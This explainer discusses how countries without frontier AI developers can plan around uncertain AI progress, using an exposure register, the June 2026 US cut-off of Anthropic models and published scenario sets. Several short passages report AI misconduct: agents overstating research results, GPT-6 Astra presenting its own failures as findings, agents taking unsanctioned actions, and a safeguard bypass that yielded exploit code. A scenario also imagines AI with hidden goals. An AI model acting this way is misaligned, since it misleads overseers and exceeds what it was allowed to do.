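# How governments without frontier AI developers can plan when experts disagree about AI's future

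## Which governments are concerned and what experts disagree about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. All other governments have to write budgets, laws and treaties around a technology whose pace they do not control. Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve and what it will do to economies. Planners in water supply, defense and climate policy have faced similar problems. They usually describe several possible futures, look for policies that work acceptably in most of them, and agree in advance which warning signs will trigger which actions.

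### Governments that do not set the pace

A non-frontier government hosts no leading frontier developer and cannot decide how fast frontier models advance. Writers on AI policy often call these countries "middle powers", which suggests a ranking by wealth, but their position is what matters for planning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition with a numerical threshold. Its test is whether any developer headquartered in the country had, by July 30, 2026, trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the line set in California's Senate Bill 53.

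France and Canada fall just outside the frontier on this test. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their computing power below the threshold. One large training run by Mistral could move France inside the frontier. The French government would then have some authority over a frontier developer, but still none over the leading American firms.

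Britain is hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Britain also runs the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models and sometimes has information other governments lack. For example, Schwab and colleagues cite its July 2026 account of nineteen events, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. A British law could bind DeepMind's London staff, but Alphabet could move the work, and the other leading developers would carry on. For planning purposes, Britain therefore looks like a government without frontier developers, but with unusually good information.

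These governments keep a good deal of power over AI once it exists. They can buy it or refuse to, regulate its use, train people to work with it, form alliances, and in some cases supply things that developers need, such as chipmaking equipment or energy. A hypothetical country might have 10 million people, a GDP of $500 billion, no frontier developer, and ministries, banks and hospitals that run on American models and cloud services. Its government could keep an American model out of schools or pay to train nurses to use one, but it could not delay the next model by a month.

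On paper, most such governments already do more than this. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the European Union none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument they discuss, thinks these governments can be useful by governing how people deploy models. Others still hope that a large market can change the models themselves, which depends on what its rules demand. A developer can cheaply supply extra paperwork to one market, but building a separate model for each market costs so much that a rule about the model itself may become the global default.

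### What AI already does

Experts disagree mostly about what comes next. As of December 2026, AI models can do much of the software engineering that AI research needs, create training datasets, and improve a system against a defined score, according to Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to compare programmers working with and without AI, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without it (METR, 2026). AI systems also have harmful abilities. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to a note to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

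Reliability is the weak point of AI agents, which fail in roughly one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Experts disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance, how large the gap between the best models and the cheap ones will remain, and how fast economies will absorb AI. People often confuse these questions, such as when someone cites weak productivity figures to argue that models have stopped improving. The invented country's emergency planning depends mostly on the first question, its choice between renting American models and running its own on the second, and its retraining budget on the third.

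### How fast capabilities advance

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

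The main measurement, an index of capability scores, has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain, as METR acknowledges. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. This range matters for planning because progress that would have taken two years at the old pace takes about eighteen months at 1.3 times that pace, a little over a year at 1.9, and eight months at 3.

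In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Then, in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to design, train and debug their successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. Both statements can be true if AI help has only offset the growing difficulty of research. Kavukcuoglu may also have spoken more loosely in the interview than the company did in its formal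 report.

Owen and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked for a new training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments, which can make chance gains look like progress, and overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still could not fully match its method.

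This conflicts less with METR's finding than it first seems to, because AI can double the pace of a laboratory full of people and still fail at a research project with no people in it. Experts disagree about how long AI research will keep needing people. Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating its own research, but they also call recent progress exceptionally fast, and their test covers a single invention. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

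Forecasts do little to narrow the disagreement. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a combined estimate of a 50 percent chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked instead when every occupation would become fully automatable, the researchers gave 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that these views are not firmly held. The survey also predates all the models discussed above.

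Shorter-range forecasts have also been wrong, and two recent ones were too conservative. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) recorded that Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, five months before the date its August forecast had given a 10 percent chance. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Two misses are weak evidence of a general bias, since people talk about the forecasts that events overtook.

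### How large the frontier gap stays

The frontier gap is the difference in ability between the best models and the cheap or openly available ones. If it stays small, the invented country can run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and use) on its own computers and lose little. If it grows, the country depends on foreign companies for models near the best, and that access can end, as it did for foreign users in June 2026.

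There is decent evidence that the gap between publicly available closed models and open-weight ones has been small. Stanford's 2025 AI Index compared models on a ranking built from users' votes between anonymous answers. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 8.0 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. Todd (2026) says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open models also holds prices down. If so, buyers outside the frontier countries have some bargaining power.

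But votes on chat answers are a poor guide to how models perform on long, difficult tasks, and none of this covers models that companies keep to themselves. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the underlying pace has barely changed, but the internal models rule that out. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary customer uses. The companies do guard their lead. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

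So there are two gaps, and they may move in opposite directions. Open-weight models could keep up with public ones while both fall further behind what developers use internally. A small country would notice only that open-weight models were keeping up. How much the gaps matter depends on the task. An older model may draft letters for the benefits office well, but a cyber defense team facing an attacker with a better model has a serious problem. Of the three disagreements, this one has the least public evidence, because outsiders have no regular way to measure unreleased models.

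### How fast economies absorb AI

Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in the part of 2026 he covers. Over the first two years, that is about fifteenfold growth. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Revenue also doesn't show how far companies have reorganized their work around AI, since they can pay for a tool long before they do so.

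That delay is central to the best-known case for slow absorption, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They argue that a new method must first become a product, then be adopted by organizations, and that people must then change jobs, rules and habits to suit it. That last stage is limited by how fast people can change. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to spread over decades too, however good the models get.

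Epoch AI's tests on its own office work point to another explanation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI output on tasks such as graphic design and research planning by the standard they apply to staff. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and every piece would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the newest, met the employee standard.

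Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets it right first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. They expect the same to happen with more tasks. Their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether poor output or organizations hold adoption back. Better models will remove the first obstacle, perhaps quite suddenly in some occupations, but may change little for years where organizations are the obstacle. Probably both views are true in different places, since a small design firm can switch in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch's evidence comes from one research group whose staff know AI unusually well, so it applies better to the design firm than to the hospital.

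### Why the experts may not settle this in time

Governments can usually put odds on the unknowns they face, and unknowns of this kind are called risks. Suppose the invented country has long river records showing that a flood costing $2 billion comes about once in fifty years. The expected loss is $40 million a year, so a barrier that prevents the damage for $30 million a year is worth buying. An official who disagrees can check the records.

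Suppose the same country could pay $30 million a year for a backup that would prevent a $2 billion loss if its foreign AI services went down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of that at 1 in 10, which makes the expected loss $200 million a year and the backup well worth buying. Another puts it at 1 in 500, which makes the expected loss $4 million and the backup not worth buying. There is no long record of such failures to show which adviser is right. The minister could average the two estimates, but the average depends on how much to trust each adviser, which is also in dispute. This situation is called deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them.

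Bun (2023) argues in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on New Zealand's AI policy, that even the range of possible outcomes is unknowable. That may be right over thirty years, but it seems too strong for the next five, because the main possibilities already have names and some governments have published scenarios that describe them. Experts still disagree about how likely each one is.

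Waiting for that agreement is a problem because measurement is getting harder as AI improves. METR's trial with programmers gave an unreliable result, probably an underestimate, because many of the people who relied most on AI did not take part. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that the skills most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking better data, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, but developers alone hold most of those figures, and a foreign finance ministry cannot demand them.

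Access to companies' internal evidence would not settle the disagreement either. METR saw the internal evidence that Anthropic later redacted, and it reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company's assessment of its own models can also lag behind their progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by the time the company assessed them.

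Meanwhile, some decisions have fixed dates. If the invented country wants a large data center to have power in 2031, and a grid connection takes four years (again an illustrative figure), it has to apply in 2027. The ministry has to sign the application without knowing whether those four years will bring four years of AI progress, at the old pace, or more than seven years' worth, at METR's central estimate.

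## Listing what the country depends on and what it controls

The ministry signing that grid application can find out what the country already depends on, even though it cannot know how fast AI will advance. An exposure register lists these dependencies and records who supplies each one, how quickly someone could withdraw it, what would replace it and how soon, and what the country would lose in the meantime. Officials who disagree about AI's future can still agree on most of these entries.

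The cost of a withdrawal is roughly the loss per day multiplied by the number of days without the service. That number is the time needed to switch to a replacement, less any warning, or the length of the outage if that is shorter. Suppose the invented country's hospitals use an American model to write up doctors' notes, which saves 10,000 doctors an hour a day each. At $60 an hour, losing the model costs $600,000 per working day. If the hospitals need 60 working days to choose, test and install another model, a long outage costs them $36 million. If they have already tested a substitute and can switch in two days, it costs $1.2 million. (These figures, like all those for the invented country, are illustrative.)

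Until the summer of 2026, the withdrawal time for a frontier model was a guess.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their systems first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the named partners as mainly American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

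On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations based in more than fifteen countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The countries include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic's announcement concerned organizations, although some later accounts describe it as access for fifteen partner governments, so a country's water company could be in the program even if its cyber agency is not.

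On June 9, Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

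The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use these abilities.

A lawyer filling in the register in May could reasonably have written that Washington had no power to restrict remote use of American AI models through export controls. The Commerce Department had held in three published opinions that using American software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

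Foreign governments could do little except ask for access back. On June 14 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Three days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about supplying the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). The European Union, whose cyber agency had also lost access, negotiated directly with the White House (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

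On June 26 the Commerce Department sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. These were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the cyber defenders in partner countries whom the order had cut off still had to wait.

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only about 20 partners approved by the US government could use them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a response to a government request. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, goes further and says the government barred the release. Either way, a government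 can keep a model from foreign users without issuing an order they could challenge in court.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. It had made several promises in return, including to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). GPT-5.6 opened to the public on July 9, after the Commerce Department approved it (Quartz, 2026). Even then, no binding standards for such releases existed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday...*.

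An American order can withdraw a frontier model within hours and without warning, and one such order kept Fable 5 from its users for nearly three weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses had already built the withdrawn models into their work and had to stop mid-task. But the episode is much weaker evidence about cost, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could fall back on an older Claude model. Losing every American model after years of use would cost far more.

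Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch", but the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that it was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right, since American customers lost the models as well. The motive affects how likely a repeat is, but an accidental cutoff gives an ally no more warning than a deliberate one.

### Cloud services and chips

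Cloud services need a different entry. According to *Dependence Day?* (2026), an advisory note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, large or lasting cut-offs of office software and cloud hosting are unlikely. The note gives a counterexample from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents, because of an American executive order. The invented country is friendlier to American business than Venezuela was, so its ministries can treat a cloud cut-off as improbable. They should still list it, because moving a bank or a tax office to another host could take years.

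Chips already installed keep working whatever a foreign government decides, but an export rule can stop the next delivery. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted the world into three groups, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced limits on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. A country that had planned a data center around its place in those groups would have had to revise its plans within four months. It could not easily have bought computing power elsewhere, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems. The invented country rents most of its computing power, so a chip shortage would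 reach it mainly through its cloud providers.

### Which uses need a frontier model

Suddenly losing access to a model is a serious problem only for uses that a cheaper model can't serve. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the distinction between these uses and those that "good enough" AI can serve as critical and often unresolved. The memo, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, is based partly on a June 2026 workshop.

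A ministry can run a trial to find out whether a task needs a frontier model. It takes a sample of real work, such as 200 letters to benefit claimants, and has a frontier model and an open-weight model write each one. Staff then grade the letters by the standard they apply to colleagues, without knowing which model wrote them, much as Epoch AI did with its own office tasks. If the open-weight letters pass about as often, the benefits office does not need a frontier model for this work. The sample has to include hard cases, since an average can hide the one letter in fifty that wrongly ends someone's payments.

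Fraud investigators and cyber defenders also have to check what their opponents use.

Events in June and July 2026 show how much the answer can vary within a single field. Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report with other models. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model tested could write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing at the time that the order had been unnecessary, but anyone with access to those models can rerun the tests.

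Results were different on harder tasks. In July the British and American governments' testing institutes tried Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary foreign customer would get less help from those models, and so would lose less by using Kimi K3 than these figures suggest.

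The invented country's cyber agency could therefore use an open-weight model for routine scanning and would miss the frontier model mainly for the hardest work. Even for that work, a few weeks without it may do little harm. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the program's first weeks, and Anthropic says that checking and patching them is now the bottleneck. An agency with a long list of known flaws can keep patching them without a better model to find more. A year without access, while attackers use the best models, would be much more dangerous. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its government, and attackers did not have such models then.

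The register should show the date of each trial, because a task that needs a frontier model this year may not need one next year. OpenAI's mid-priced Terra model, released with GPT-5.6, performs about as well as the company's previous flagship at half the price. A task that doesn't need a frontier model now may also come to need one if an opponent becomes better equipped.

### Jobs and tax revenue

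A country that depends on foreign customers could lose them if AI works well. Suppose 200,000 people in the invented country do office work for foreign clients, such as bookkeeping, software maintenance and customer support. At an average wage of $50,000, they earn $10 billion a year, and the state collects 35 percent of that, or $3.5 billion, in taxes and contributions. If the clients replaced a quarter of these workers with AI, the state would lose $875 million a year in revenue. Supporting 50,000 unemployed people at $20,000 each would cost another $1 billion.

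The withdrawal time is the length of the clients' contracts, which the finance ministry can ask the companies for. If most contracts run for two years, the money could be gone within two or three budgets, whatever happens to the rest of the labor market. Losing access to AI can threaten the same jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies in a country without advanced models fall behind competitors that have them, and this may hurt small economies selling digital services as much as the security risk does.

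### Public savings in AI shares

Many governments also own part of the AI industry through pension reserves and sovereign wealth funds. Norway publishes the most useful figures. Its Government Pension Fund Global was worth about $2.4 trillion in August 2026, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). The fund holds about 70 percent of its money in shares worldwide. A branch of the central bank manages it and regularly runs stress tests to estimate what it would lose in a severe but plausible crisis.

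In one of the scenarios, AI fails to deliver the productivity gains that investors expect, so companies' expected cash flows fall and investors demand a higher return for holding shares. In the 2025 version, the fund would lose 35 percent of its value. Its shares alone would lose 53 percent, according to IPE, a pensions publication. In a similar scenario a year earlier, the fund would have lost 18 percent, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter to Norway's finance ministry. The estimated loss for the fund nearly doubled partly because a few large American technology companies had come to make up more of the share index. The scenarios are deliberately harsh, and the manager does not present them as forecasts.

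Part of that risk became real in the autumn of 2026. Norway's wealth fund lost more than $160 billion, about 8 percent of its value, in a little over four months, mostly on American companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026). Rising interest rates contributed to the losses as well as AI shares. Euronews' *World's largest wealth fund posts $30bn loss as rising rates hit bonds* (2026) reported that the fund lost about $30 billion in the third quarter as higher rates hit its bonds. The size of that quarterly loss suggests that most of the fall came after September.

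A fall like this affects public services through the budget. The fund pays for a quarter of Norway's national budget, and the government may spend no more than 3 percent of the fund's value each year, according to a speech published by Norges Bank Investment Management (2026). If the government were spending up to that limit and applied the limit immediately after a 35 percent loss, the national budget would lose nearly 9 percent of its funding.

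The manager does not recommend selling. A cap on technology shares would miss many companies outside that sector whose prices also depend on AI, and since 1994 tighter caps on single companies would consistently have lowered returns. The fund is also too large to sell quickly in a crisis. The manager concludes in its letter that Norway must accept the risk as part of owning the whole market. This is reasonable for a fund with a very long horizon, but less so for a pension reserve that has to pay out next year.

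Suppose the invented country has a $100 billion pension reserve with 60 percent in global shares. If those shares fell by the 53 percent in Norway's test and the reserve's bonds held their value, the country would lose about $32 billion, or more than 6 percent of GDP. The reserve would probably not lose value in the same future as the country loses office jobs, because AI good enough to replace bookkeepers should be good for AI shares. Selling all its AI shares would therefore leave the country more exposed if AI succeeds.

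### What the country controls

A government can ask the same questions about things other countries need from it. How long could buyers manage without the item, who else makes it, and how soon could those producers expand? Winter-Levy and his colleagues distinguish countries deeply embedded in the AI supply chain from those that mainly feel its effects. Besides parts for that chain, the Stanford memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centers, a large market and valuable local data as sources of leverage. It also warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because buyers then look for other suppliers. How to use this leverage and whether to build a national model are questions of strategy.

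Suppose a company in the invented country makes specialized vacuum valves for chip factories. The country also has spare hydroelectric power, but many other places can offer that. Its 10 million consumers are too few to worry an American developer. Only the valves go into the register, which now looks like this.

| Item | Who supplies it, and who could stop it | Time to withdraw | Replacement, and time to switch | Loss (illustrative) |
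|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for the cyber agency | American developer; US government | Hours | Open-weight model, weaker on the hardest tasks; 3 weeks | Slower discovery of flaws, and a higher chance of a serious attack |
| Model for hospital notes | American developer; US government | Hours | Open-weight model; 60 working days, or 2 if already tested | $600,000 per working day |
| Cloud hosting for ministries and banks | American cloud companies; US government | Days, but unlikely | European or state-run hosting; 2 years | $140 million a day if a tenth of the economy stops |
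| Taxes from office work for foreign clients | Foreign clients | 1 to 3 years, as contracts end | Other jobs after retraining; several years | $1.9 billion a year, including benefits, if a quarter of the jobs go |
| Pension reserve of $100 billion | World stock markets | Days or weeks | None; a recovery could take a decade | $32 billion |
| Vacuum valves for chip factories (the country controls these) | Domestic company; the country's own government | 6 months, while buyers use up their stocks | A foreign rival; 2 years to expand | $2 billion a year in exports if the country stops selling |

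The items listed also depend on each other. An open-weight substitute for the hospital model, run on an American cloud, would have stayed available under an order like June's, which covered two named models. It would stop working if the country lost access to the cloud. Buyers would struggle for about eighteen months without the country's valves, but that leverage helps little in a dispute that Washington settles in three weeks.

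### Two common errors

A data center on a country's own soil does not guarantee access to AI models, though governments often count it as independence. On the evening of June 12, Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Customers lost the models even if their data had never left Frankfurt or Tokyo. Days before the order, Chatham House made the related point that the link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defense is weak. A government assessing a data center should ask who holds the models' weights, who can revoke the software licenses and where replacement chips would come from. If the state can run the data center with open-weight models it has already downloaded, it is protected, but only for tasks those models do well enough.

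The other error is to list suppliers without withdrawal times. A ministry that buys from both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one company fails or raises its prices, but one decision in Washington can stop both. On June 26, nearly all foreign users lost access to both companies' newest models because the US government had intervened with each. A list without times also makes the hospital model and the cloud contract look like the same kind of problem. The hospitals could lose their model tonight and, with a little preparation, replace it by the end of the week. The cloud contract will probably never be cut off, but if it were, the tax office would need two years to move.

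## Building a set of scenarios

The exposure register treats each loss separately, but some losses tend to occur together, while others, such as the loss of the invented country's office jobs and of its pension reserve, probably do not. Scenarios show these connections. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future that planners use to test plans, not as a forecast.

Choosing which five scenarios for AI in 2030 to use is harder than writing them, because leaving out the future in which a policy fails can make that policy look good. The British government has published its method for choosing scenarios in enough detail for others to copy.

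### How Britain chose its scenarios

British officials built their first set of scenarios in 2023, when they needed material quickly for that November's AI Safety Summit. They consulted more than 70 experts, and the work became *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. In June 2026 the office replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which also explains the four stages of the original method.

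The officials first looked for critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and that nobody can predict well. They settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries treat each other over it. They drew an axis for each, running between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

Two extremes on each of five axes give 32 combinations. Many make no sense, so the officials used morphological analysis to find those. In this technique, a group compares each outcome on one axis with each outcome on the others and throws out pairs that could not occur together. This saves effort because one impossible pair rules out many combinations. For example, if the group agreed that people would never use very unsafe AI widely, that judgment would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can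 combine in eight ways.

The British team narrowed the options to 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A scenario's inclusion is therefore not evidence that it is likely. The officials then wrote a full narrative for each of the five. They left out anything the British government might do, so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios.

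The 2026 update has six uncertainties. After comments from reviewers, the office separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many people. The update scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. The scores cover only the range that the office thinks plausible, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026. Four of the five scenarios rework ones from 2023, so the earlier vote still influences the set.

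### The five British futures

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. In Slow Burn, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 temporarily holds back growth, employers give AI little freedom to act, and most of the job losses are among junior staff. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. Businesses get cheap tools, but so do attackers, who generally stay ahead of defenders. Chinese systems become the usual choice outside the United States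 and Europe.

In two of the scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030. In Augmented Growth, the better outcome, legal limits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply AI to nearly everyone, and employers replace staff with it. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad.

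In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks. The leading AI has acquired hidden goals during training and already controls critical systems. The American government shares its best AI with Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance after several months, and with the public several months after that. The invented country is not in the alliance, so it has to wait for the public release.

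### Four other sets

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, offers a narrower set that covers only what AI will be able to do. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each scenario scores AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems scored 2 or 3 in late 2024. The paper also gives reasons for and against each trajectory and adds variants, such as a "Forgetful AI" that improves quickly but remains poor at learning on the job.

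Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment build four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress and the size of the frontier gap. Fast progress with a large gap produces "Chokepoint World", in which Washington has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. The other three are "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". The researchers concede that the two variables are not fully independent, since heavy spending on computing power could speed up progress and widen the gap at once. Still, the approach has the advantage that a minister can remember all four scenarios.

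The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 parameters and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were reasonably independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no statement that someone could later check, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine statements give 512 combinations, from which CFG developed the five scenarios in *The future of AI*: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each scenario has two endings.

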